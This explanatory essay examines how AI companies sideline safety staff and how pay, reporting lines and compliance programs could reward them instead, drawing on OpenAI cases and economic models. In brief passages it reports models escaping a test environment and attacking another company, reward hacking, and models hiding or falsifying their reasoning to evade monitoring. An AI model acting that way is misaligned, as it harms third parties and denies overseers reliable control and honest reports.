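# Designing incentives so safety staff inside AI companies are rewarded rather than sidelined

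## Safety staff in AI companies and the ways they are sidelined

Safety staff are the employees of an AI company whose job is to find, measure, reduce or report the risks of the company's own AI systems. The best-known groups work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety finding may call for delaying a model, restricting it or training it in a more expensive way. The managers who would have to deal with these consequences usually also control the pay, staffing and prospects of the people who made the finding. Older industries have the same arrangement. Banks pay the risk officers who question their trades, and nuclear operators pay the engineers who may want a reactor shut down.

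When the arrangement fails, the company usually keeps some or all of its safety staff but sidelines them, leaving them without influence over what it builds and releases. A series of budget decisions, each defensible at the time, can do this as thoroughly as a hostile executive can, even if nobody intends it.

### The work, the rules and the release decision

Evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and how to tell whether it does. Other staff build monitoring systems, including tools that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of rule-breaking. Policy staff draft the company's rules and deal with governments. Incident responders take over when something has gone wrong. Blockport's *OpenAI releases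 Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarizes OpenAI's procedure, in which automated monitoring, an employee or a user can raise the alarm, and a response team then works out the cause and extent of the problem and contains it. Others write up the results. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

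Much of this work refers back to a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. This second document covers models that the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

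Safety staff supply evidence for a release decision. Executives normally make the decision, and at some companies a board committee can stop them. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can require changes to a model or halt its release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review. But a committee can act only on the information that reaches it, so the standing of the safety staff who supply that information matters a good deal.

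### How a company sidelines its safety staff

A company can sideline safety staff by denying them the resources to run larger experiments, even as their research officially continues. It can exclude them from a decision, or consult them and then overrule them. It can break up a team and divide its work among other groups, while every member keeps a job. It can stall their careers by passing them over for promotion or giving the interesting projects to others. It can also dismiss them, though outsiders often cannot tell whether a dismissal had anything to do with dissent. For example, OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

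Stalled careers are hard to document publicly because the evidence is in personnel files. It is easier to document cases where companies deny safety teams resources, overrule them or reorganize them, and the best-documented examples all come from OpenAI. That may be as much because of how many OpenAI employees have talked to reporters as because of any difference between OpenAI and its competitors.

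The clearest case of a safety team being denied resources is OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 to work out how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly committed to give it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, meaning time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models, is scarce, and alignment researchers without it can test their ideas only on small models. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen people familiar with the team that it never received close to that share. It got far less, through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity between budget rounds, but leadership routinely turned the team down. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using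 a weaker model to control a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

The wording of the pledge made this easy. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean a fifth of the compute stock in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing until 2026 and still keep its word, and no one inside or outside the company could show otherwise. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. A safety team can't easily use a promise of resources to argue for its share in a budget meeting if the promise has no schedule, no agreed base and nobody to check it.

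Jan Leike, who led the team with the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that same month, and his resignation is the standard example of safety staff being overruled. Leike wrote that his long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities had reached "a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024), and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His resignation and the team's shortage of compute are part of the same story, so they do not count as two independent pieces of evidence. Losing an argument is also not the same as being sidelined, since somebody has to set priorities, and a company in which safety staff won every dispute would ship nothing. But this case looks like more than a lost argument because, by Leike's account, the disagreement went on for a long time and the team was "struggling for compute" during the last months.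 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked Leike but favored a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less weight on theoretical work about future ones.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. What happened to the team in the summer of 2026 is disputed. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) described his replacement as an executive in charge of both sets of teams. In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team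 at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed that report and the reason OpenAI gave, which was streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

OpenAI rejected the account a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both versions have separate people in charge of separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The versions differ over whether a team still exists above those people. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now held the whole picture. If that is right, the loss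 would not show on an organization chart, but it could make dangers that cross subjects easier to miss. For example, a model that is only moderately good at both hacking and improving itself might worry a group that looked at the two abilities together, even if each specialist passed it.

The case for such mergers is reasonable. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model learn of problems earlier, when they are easier to fix, while a separate department may end up reviewing finished products that nobody wants to reopen. Altman and Brockman made roughly this argument in 2024, when they called for a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". The drawback is that one person responsible for both safety and research now settles disagreements between them within a single department. Previously, two executives would have had to settle them in front of a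 third.

### Warnings from employees in 2026

Some of the most widely read complaints of 2026 came from outside the safety staff. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". An Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The accusation was narrower than its reception suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake, because people who see the hazard clearly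 carry on, believing that a competitor will move faster if they stop.

In an interview with Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon reported having seen no case of Anthropic compromising safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it might: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, whose shares vest only after six, and so forfeited all of them. Giving up the shares partly answers critics who regard talk of extinction as a way to raise valuations, although Coxon still held equity in OpenAI.

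The reaction of colleagues was more unusual than the resignation. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted two who endorsed the warning under their own names while still in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, added that concern generally rises with seniority. That two senior safety researchers could say such things in public is evidence against the simple view that their employer silences safety staff. But staff can speak candidly without controlling what the company does, and neither researcher claimed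 that speaking out had changed what Anthropic would train next.

Robinson, who wrote the 12 launch reports, left OpenAI a few weeks later. An essay in The Atlantic on October 3 argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI hurries from one release to the next without enough time for caution. Interviewed by Simon (2026) for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson blamed the company's culture. The News International also described the complaint as one about culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's testimony bears more directly on safety staff than Coxon's does, because Robinson prepared the evidence on which launches were based.

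By late November, the worry had moved to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. One reason is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating. Monitoring has also grown harder. Staff used to catch bad behavior by reading a model's step-by-step reasoning, but the most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or give a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profit over safety, and several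 called executives out of touch with the severity of the risks.

Two dozen anonymous sources are a lot for a news story, but they are no basis for estimating what share of several thousand employees agree. OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed for security reasons. One option under debate is for the companies to keep their best models for internal use only. Customers and independent researchers would then never handle these models, and the employees who test them would be almost the only people in a position to notice a danger. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point, telling Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

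### Scarce researchers and standing authority

There is good evidence, however, that some employees have a great deal of power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and shape company policy. These researchers are scarce, and the companies cannot build better models without them. Competition in 2025 drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Brockman dropped a planned further donation of $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had publicly attacked. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting it, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. In its own announcement, OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety requirements and lists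 four California bills it supports, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must now prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

It is uncertain how much of the shift the researchers caused. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed it to what the company sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were also adapting to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after safety incidents. But the researchers clearly played some part, so employees at these companies have some power.

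Suppose that a researcher threatens to leave unless the company changes a decision. If only money matters, the company gives way only when the loss from the departure, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the researcher really going, exceeds the cost of giving way. The loss is enormous for a scientist on whom the next model depends, but small for an evaluator whom the company could replace in a few months, however good the evaluator's evidence. Dropping a $25 million donation costs less than a single pay package at the top of the market, and supporting a state bill may cost little if regulation is coming anyway. Delaying a flagship model in the middle of a race could cost far more. One would therefore expect star researchers to influence donations and lobbying more readily than launches. Curi's examples fit that expectation, though they are too few to confirm it.

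The inequality is also not specific to safety. A star employee who wants more chips for a faster model bargains with the same L, perhaps against the alignment team's request for those chips. And an employee can carry out the threat to resign only once. After Coxon resigned, the public knew more about the mood inside Anthropic, but the company had one fewer critic on its staff.

The Superalignment team shows how much this kind of influence depends on individuals. Sutskever had voted as a board member to fire Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble over compute then grew worse, and the team had lost the one member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share. Another source disputed the timing and said the shortage went back to the team's beginning. The first account suggests that the team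 lost its influence when it lost Sutskever, while the second suggests that even the backing of a cofounder and chief scientist had not been enough to secure the compute the company had publicly promised.

Influence attached to a role does not depend on how hard the person holding it would be to replace. The next chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, inherits the same power to ask for a delay. An evaluator whose sign-off the rules require has a little of this influence too. But whoever controls the organization chart can usually abolish a role or divide it up, which is why the quarrel over the Preparedness team was about more than a name. Influence of this kind is only as secure as the arrangements that protect it, and a company has several of those to design.

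Reporting channels, such as a hotline or a named officer, let employees raise a concern without going through the manager responsible for the problem. Whether employees dare to use them depends on protection against retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern. The form of pay matters as well as the amount, because an employee who holds mostly company shares can lose money when a safety finding delays a launch. Performance reviews and promotions determine whether finding a serious problem counts as good work or as obstructing other people's work. Clawbacks can hold executives accountable for overruling a warning by letting the company take back pay they have already received. The reporting line determines who supervises safety staff, sets their pay and can remove them, and therefore whether the board hears from them directly or only through management. An escalation path sets the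 order in which people must consider a concern, and it has to end with someone who can act on it.

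## Why ordinary career incentives favor silence

All of these arrangements are meant to work by changing what an employee gains or loses from looking into a risk and telling someone about it. Economists have studied the decisions to investigate and to report for decades, mostly with simple mathematical models of a principal, who sets the pay, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. In these models, even a company that sincerely wants to hear about danger can arrange pay and promotion so that its staff do better by keeping quiet.

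### Release dates against risk reduction

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes one of its main examples from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but barely measure curiosity and creative thinking. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, so that a flat salary would work better than a bonus tied to only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

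The simplest version of their model has one agent and two tasks. For an AI company, call the effort that goes into meeting a release date d, and the effort that goes into reducing the model's risks s. Anyone with a calendar can see whether a team met its date. Nobody can see the accident that careful work prevented. The company can therefore attach a bonus, b, only to d:

pay = salary + b × d

An hour spent on either task makes the next hour on the other more of a burden. When b is zero, the employee still does some of both, because Holmstrom and Milgrom sensibly assume that people like working up to a point. As b rises, d goes up and s goes down.

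How large should the bonus be? If the company can measure d exactly, their formula comes down to this:

best b = value of an extra hour on d − (value of an hour on s × hours of s that the extra hour displaces)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra hour spent on meeting a deadline is worth $300 to the company and displaces half an hour of risk work worth $1,000 an hour. The best bonus for meeting the deadline is then $300 − $500, or −$200. A company can hardly fine people for finishing on time, because they would finish late, so its best option is no bonus. If risk work is worth only $400 an hour, the best bonus is $100. A company that undervalues risk reduction will therefore sincerely conclude that it should reward speed.

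Promotions for people who ship, and shares that gain value with each successful launch, discourage staff from raising concerns that could delay a release, just as a bonus for punctuality would. Safety teams can have the same problem, because a manager can count the safety reports an evaluator finished before launch much more easily than the dangers a slower evaluator would have found.

Holmstrom and Milgrom propose two solutions. The company can weaken the reward for the measured task, so the employee gives up less by working on the unmeasured one. Or it can split the tasks, giving the easily measured work to one employee with strong incentives and the rest to another on a nearly flat salary. The second solution is an economic argument for having separate safety staff and against putting one executive in charge of both research and safety, as OpenAI reportedly did in July 2026. However, combining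 the roles is supposed to give earlier warning of problems, a benefit the model leaves out.

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes the best direct test. The researchers offered 126 workers at five electronics and clock manufacturers in Fujian, China, a bonus for output worth about 40% of base pay. Management normally checked quality only lightly and could not trace a faulty unit to the person who had made it, so the researchers hired inspectors who secretly traced defects to individual workers. Output rose by 16.2%, and the defect rate rose by 72.4%. Workers on flat hourly wages accounted for most of this: their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7%, and the increase in defects was not statistically significant. The published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018)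 shows the same difference between the two groups.

Hong and colleagues suggest that earlier studies gave mixed results because management in many of them could see the quality of the work, so workers had reputations to protect even without a bonus for quality. They cite an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees for prompt reports. The referees got faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not get worse. Their reports to the authors, who didn't know their identities, got slightly shorter. Some workplaces fit this pattern less well. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* describes a company where performance pay raised productivity by over 40% while the quality of its installations fell.

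It is a long way from assembling alarm clocks to evaluating an AI model, and I would not carry the percentages across.

The point about visibility probably does carry over to salaried researchers, who will cut corners on risk work more readily when nobody above them can tell good risk work from bad. Economists know less about such jobs than about factory work. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999), a review of the field, found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but found that little was known about how firms motivate workers whose output is hard to measure.

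### The decision to speak

Suppose that the researcher has done the risk work anyway and found something alarming. Whether to report it is a separate choice, and a rough cost-benefit rule describes it. The researcher speaks if

q × V + R > p × L + c

Here q is the chance that the company acts on the concern because the speaker raised it, V is what that action is worth to the speaker, and R is any reward for speaking. On the other side, p is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss it would bring, and c is the time and trouble of making the case.

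If an employee has $2 million of unvested equity (promised shares the employee forfeits by leaving or being dismissed before a set date), a 10% chance of dismissal for speaking up means an expected loss of $200,000. Both numbers are illustrative, but the equity is realistic for this industry. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A few very large packages may pull that average well above what a typical evaluator gets.

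With another $10,000 for the effort, no reward, and a 5% chance that the company acts, the researcher comes out ahead only if the action is worth more than $210,000 ÷ 0.05, or $4.2 million, to the researcher personally. The table changes one term at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Remedy | Term it changes | Illustrative change | V needed to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $4.2 million |
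| An easier reporting channel | c | $10,000 to $2,000 | $4.04 million |
| Protection from retaliation | p | 10% to 5% | $2.2 million |
| More cash, less unvested equity | L | $2 million to $1 million | $2.2 million |
| Credit in pay and promotion | R | $0 to $50,000 | $3.2 million |
| Executive clawbacks | q, by making warnings costly to ignore | 5% to 10% | $2.1 million |
| An escalation path or a line to the board | q | 5% to 20% | $1.05 million |

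The table is no basis for ranking the remedies, because the sizes of the changes are assumptions. It does show why a hotline alone may achieve little, since the effort of filling in a form was never the main deterrent to speaking up.

V is the value to the speaker, which may be a tiny fraction of the value to everyone else. If a delay prevents a disaster that would have cost society billions, the researcher who argued for the delay receives almost none of that benefit. If someone else on the team will probably report the same problem, another report adds little to the chance of action, so q is small for each of them and they may all wait for someone else to speak up.

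Staff only have to believe the threat for it to discourage them from speaking up. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI in October 2026 wrote afterward that the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Even if OpenAI is right, a colleague who doubts it will estimate p to be higher than before. L also need not include dismissal. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings for fear of damage to their reputations. "AI workers" is a broad label, and people's accounts of their own silence are weak evidence of how often serious warnings go unspoken, but the fear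 is consistent with the rule.

Companies can also change these incentives by setting rules for internal debate. *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, by Argyres and Mui, models an organization that wants the information in dissent without encouraging people to use dissent for their own ends. In the model, rules that require logical argument and bind both sides equally change how members weigh whether to speak. At an AI company, such rules might require an evaluator to present test results and the product manager to answer them, so that neither could win by questioning the other's loyalty.

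### Why advisers agree with the boss

A researcher may also speak but slant the message, which is perhaps more common than speaking plainly or staying silent. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen even in a firm that would prefer the truth. The firm wants its employee to investigate something carefully, but it has no objective measure of careful work. So the supervisor judges the employee's report against what the supervisor already believes. The employee expects this and moves the report toward the supervisor's opinion.

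A manager might take a quick look at a new model and think it is safe, while an evaluator's tests suggest otherwise. If the manager treats agreement as a sign of competence, an honest report looks like poor work, however good the tests were. This can happen even if the manager doesn't want to suppress anything, because the firm is trying to reward effort and can check it only against the manager's opinion. In Prendergast's model, a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. The desire to conform also tends to push decisions to the top of the firm.

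Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off. They proved that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both full effort and truthful reports, so in theory incentive pay does not have to produce conformity. Their result is less reassuring for a safety team whose yearly rating rests on a manager's general impression, which is nothing like an optimally designed contract.

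*Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) found that directly monitoring supervisors' judgments can create yes men. Its model predicts that firms will instead make pay less sensitive to performance and hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules, even though everyone knows the rules sometimes reward the wrong person.

Hiring people who share the company's aims does not solve the problem either. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the boss about several projects and wants nearly what the boss wants, except that the adviser ignores the value of rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, the adviser recommends whichever project looks better, even when both people would be happier with another. A safety team might behave similarly if it wanted some safeguard adopted and feared that leadership would adopt none. It could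 propose the safeguard that looks good in a demonstration and not mention the more useful one.

### Paying someone to argue one side

If neutral advisers drift toward the boss's views, a company might instead appoint people to argue opposing sides, as courts do with prosecution and defense. *Partisan Advocates* traces the economic theory behind this approach to work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in 1999.

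Suppose one analyst can look for evidence that a launch is safe, evidence that it is dangerous, or both. Each search succeeds with probability x. The company can base the analyst's reward only on the decision that follows, so it pays a bonus when the findings settle the matter either way. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the analyst gets no bonus. The chance of earning the bonus is therefore x for an analyst who searches on one side and 2x(1 − x) for one who searches on both. At x = 60%, doing the second search doubles the work and lowers that chance from 60% to 48%, so the analyst will search on only one side.

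The searches can instead be split between two people, each paid when their own side wins. When the other person searches, the one looking for danger wins with probability x(1 − x), or 24%, if they search too, and never wins if they don't. With a large enough bonus, both search. Each is biased, but the decision-maker sees more evidence than a neutral analyst would have provided.

*Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information itself as well as the decision, and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. However, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit in advance to payments that depend on the outcome. An AI company would be unwise to pay safety researchers a bonus for every delayed launch, because they would find reasons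 for delay everywhere and colleagues would soon stop listening. The more useful lesson is that both sides of a launch decision need an advocate. Product teams already argue for launch and gain from it. If the company asks its safety staff to be balanced and gives nobody the job of making the best case for delay, the decision-maker hears an advocate only for launch.

### When independent control fails

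An advocate can still lose every argument, so banks also give risk managers the power to refuse a trade. In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), written after the credit crisis, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar asked why that power had so often failed. They built on their theory of optimal dissent, in which a boss makes better choices when he needs the cooperation of a subordinate who does not share his bias. The boss expects resistance to a bad project and picks a better one from the start, so the subordinate may never refuse anything.

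In one model, a trader chooses between a safer and a riskier asset, and a risk manager approves or blocks the choice. The trader leans toward the riskier asset because she shares in gains but not in losses. Suppose the available evidence favors the safer asset and is right 75% of the time. Without a risk manager, the trader follows the evidence unless success with the riskier asset would pay her more than three times as much as success with the safer one. Now suppose there is a risk manager who earns the same from either success, and his chance of approving an asset is proportional to his expected reward. He is then three times as likely to approve the safer asset, so the trader follows the evidence unless success with the riskier one would pay her more than nine times as much.

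That protection is easy to lose. If the risk manager also earns three times as much when the riskier asset succeeds, he becomes equally likely to approve either asset. The threshold then drops from nine back to three, and his veto makes no difference. Weak evidence also weakens the protection. When the evidence is right only 60% of the time, an independent risk manager raises the threshold from 1.5 to just 2.25.

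Both failures should worry a frontier developer. Safety staff who hold a lot of company shares gain from a successful launch, much as the second risk manager gains from the riskier asset, though evidence on pay is needed to tell how strongly shares affect real employees. Independent reviewers have the least influence in the model when evidence is ambiguous, and evidence about catastrophic risks from new AI systems is often ambiguous.

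Landier and colleagues add that the trader can buy off the risk manager with the prospect of a better job. A risk manager who hopes for a lucrative job on the trading floor has reason not to make enemies there. The more the trader stands to gain relative to the risk manager, the more the trader can offer. An evaluator who hopes to move to a better-paid team building models is in much the same position, even if nobody mentions a deal.

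They also suggest charging more for projects that the evidence counts against, which a bank can do by raising the internal price of capital for a doubtful trade. In their model, a high enough surcharge always restores good choices, but it becomes less effective when information is poor or the price of risk is too low. They note that the Swiss bank UBS passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for how each unit used it. An AI company might require more testing, or more computing power for safeguards, whenever early results look bad, so that the product team has to commit more resources to continue.

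Most of this is theory, but some evidence supports the idea behind it. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, counted top executives as independent if they had joined the firm before the current chief executive took over. Firms with a smaller share of such executives had more managerial slack and lower profits. This is only a correlation, and poor results may explain the lack of independent executives, since a firm in trouble may replace its chief executive and the rest of its management together. Profitability is also a poor proxy for safety.

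### Conviction, and what rewards do to it

Many safety staff took the job because they believe the dangers are real. No one would predict Coxon's resignation, which Mills reported, from the value of the forfeited shares alone. For someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within a decade, a V of $4.2 million is not much to give up. The elite researchers Curi described also have less to fear, so their p is low.

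Commitment to safety can also favor silence. An evaluator who cares about the work stands to lose both their shares and the chance to prevent the next disaster if dismissed. They may therefore let a moderate concern go so that they still have the job when a severe one arises. Each such decision can be sound, but together they can lead to years of silence.

Rewards add a further complication, because money can weaken the motive it was meant to support, an effect psychologists and economists call crowding out. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a field study of day-care centers in Israel, some of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased and stayed high after the fines ended, apparently because parents had come to see it as something they could buy. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee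 asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility in their town. About half said yes, but support fell to about a quarter when the researchers offered compensation.

Under the rule for speaking, a reward R that lowers V, the value the speaker puts on being heard, by D helps only if R is greater than q × D, where q is the chance of action. If q is 5%, a $50,000 reward backfires only if it lowers V by more than $1 million. If q is 50%, the same reward backfires if it lowers V by more than $100,000. Cash rewards are therefore riskiest in a company that already listens. Some people also report dangers out of duty, whatever the chance of success, and the formula understates how much a reward could weaken their motivation.

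But pay did not spoil good work in every study. Among those that Hong and colleagues review, data-entry workers who received a generous flat wage did better work, although their pay did not depend on quality. Performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved the results it targeted without harming others. In the Fujian factories, an encouraging letter with no money attached raised output by 9%, and the effect lasted for the whole experiment. Parents, teachers and assembly workers are imperfect stand-ins for AI safety researchers, but these results favor good, steady pay and visible appreciation over a payment for each reported danger.

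## What research can show about compliance programs

These models can help identify incentives a company might change, but only evidence from real companies can show whether the changes reduce misconduct. Most of that evidence concerns compliance programs, which are the policies, training, reporting channels, audits and discipline a company uses to prevent and detect misconduct. Large American companies have run these programs for more than three decades and spend heavily on them. Citigroup, for example, reported 26,000 compliance staff in 2015. But researchers still know little about whether the programs work.

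### Where the standard program came from

Modern compliance programs began with defense contractors. After fraud scandals in the 1970s and 1980s, the contractors agreed to adopt internal policies for preventing and reporting misconduct, partly because they preferred this to closer outside regulation, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018). In 1991 the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges consult, extended the idea to companies in general. The Commission had considered relying on fines alone but decided it was too hard to estimate what fine would deter a company, so it chose to reward companies that policed themselves, according to *Testing Compliance* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2020).

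An effective compliance program could help cut a convicted company's fine by as much as 95%. Soltes gives the example of a company with more than 5,000 employees whose staff cause a $10 million loss. The company faces a fine of $20 million to $40 million without an effective program, and $4 million to $8 million with one.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013) sets out what a company needs to qualify. Lawyers usually count seven elements:

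1. Written standards and procedures for preventing and detecting crime.
2. Oversight by the board, a senior executive with overall responsibility, and someone who runs the program from day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board.
3. Reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority.
4. Training for everyone from directors down.
5. Monitoring and auditing, periodic evaluation of the program itself, and a channel for reporting concerns anonymously or confidentially without fear of retaliation.
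6. Incentives for following the program and discipline for breaking the rules.
7. A reasonable response to any crime the company discovers, including changes to prevent another.

A frontier developer already has rough counterparts to some of these. Its safety framework resembles the written standards, and a board committee such as OpenAI's can provide oversight. The guideline has only a few words on incentives, although they matter so much in the economic models. The Commission goes a little further in its commentary, saying that companies should hire and promote senior staff in a way that supports an ethical culture.

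Judges rarely grant the discount. Garrett and Mitchell note that the Commission recorded no company receiving credit for an effective program in fiscal years 2009 through 2012. The program matters more earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to charge a company or offer it a settlement. Their main reference is the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), a long list of questions about whether the program is well designed, has the resources and authority to function, and works in practice. Soltes pointed out that the first edition, in 2017, did not indicate what a satisfactory answer would be, although many companies treated it as a handbook.

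The September 2024 edition is still in force, now with a supplement on AI. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes the guidance in detail. The guidance creates no new legal duties. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI systems did, and of the instructions, decisions and warnings of the people around them. Prosecutors could therefore judge a company partly on a written warning from safety staff and the decision to overrule it.

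### Why a good program can look bad

Researchers and prosecutors cannot see all the misconduct in a company. They see what somebody caught:

detected cases = true violations × chance of detection

Suppose a company has 100 violations a year and detects 20% of them, so its records show 20 cases. It then introduces a good program that reduces true violations to 70. But better monitoring and employees who are less afraid to report raise the detection rate to 40%, so the records now show 28 cases. Recorded misconduct has risen by 40%, even though the program prevents 30 violations a year.

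A bad program can look good for the same reason. If managers punish people who report problems, violations might rise from 100 to 120 while detection falls to 10%, so the company would record only 12 cases. An executive with a bonus for keeping incidents low would then be rewarded because employees were afraid to report them.

One solution is to hold the chance of detection constant. If auditors thoroughly inspect a random tenth of the company's transactions both before and after the change, they should find about 10 violations the first time and 7 the second, however many employees call the hotline. Hong and colleagues' inspectors did something similar in the Fujian factories.

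A company can also measure detection directly by planting problems. If it plants 50 and staff report 20, the detection rate is about 40%. If staff also catch 28 real violations, the company can estimate that about 70 occurred. This assumes planted problems are as hard to spot as real ones. An AI company could insert an alarming but false test result into its evaluation data and see whether it reaches the person who decides on the launch. Staff should know such tests happen, or they may conclude management is trying to trap them.

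Few companies test their programs seriously. In a survey of compliance officers that Soltes cites, 70% of companies tried to measure their program's effect, but only half of those, about a third of the total, were reasonably confident they were doing it properly. To measure training, most relied on completion rates, which Soltes compares to judging a teacher by how many students hand in the final exam.

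Garrett and Mitchell call the underlying problem the compliance trap. A company that tests its compliance program may find that it wasted its money, and it creates a record that prosecutors, journalists and plaintiffs can use against it. Managers may therefore prefer not to find out whether the program works, even if they hope it does. Prosecutors required the company to evaluate its program in only 54 of the 254 settlement agreements from 2001 to 2012 that Garrett studied.

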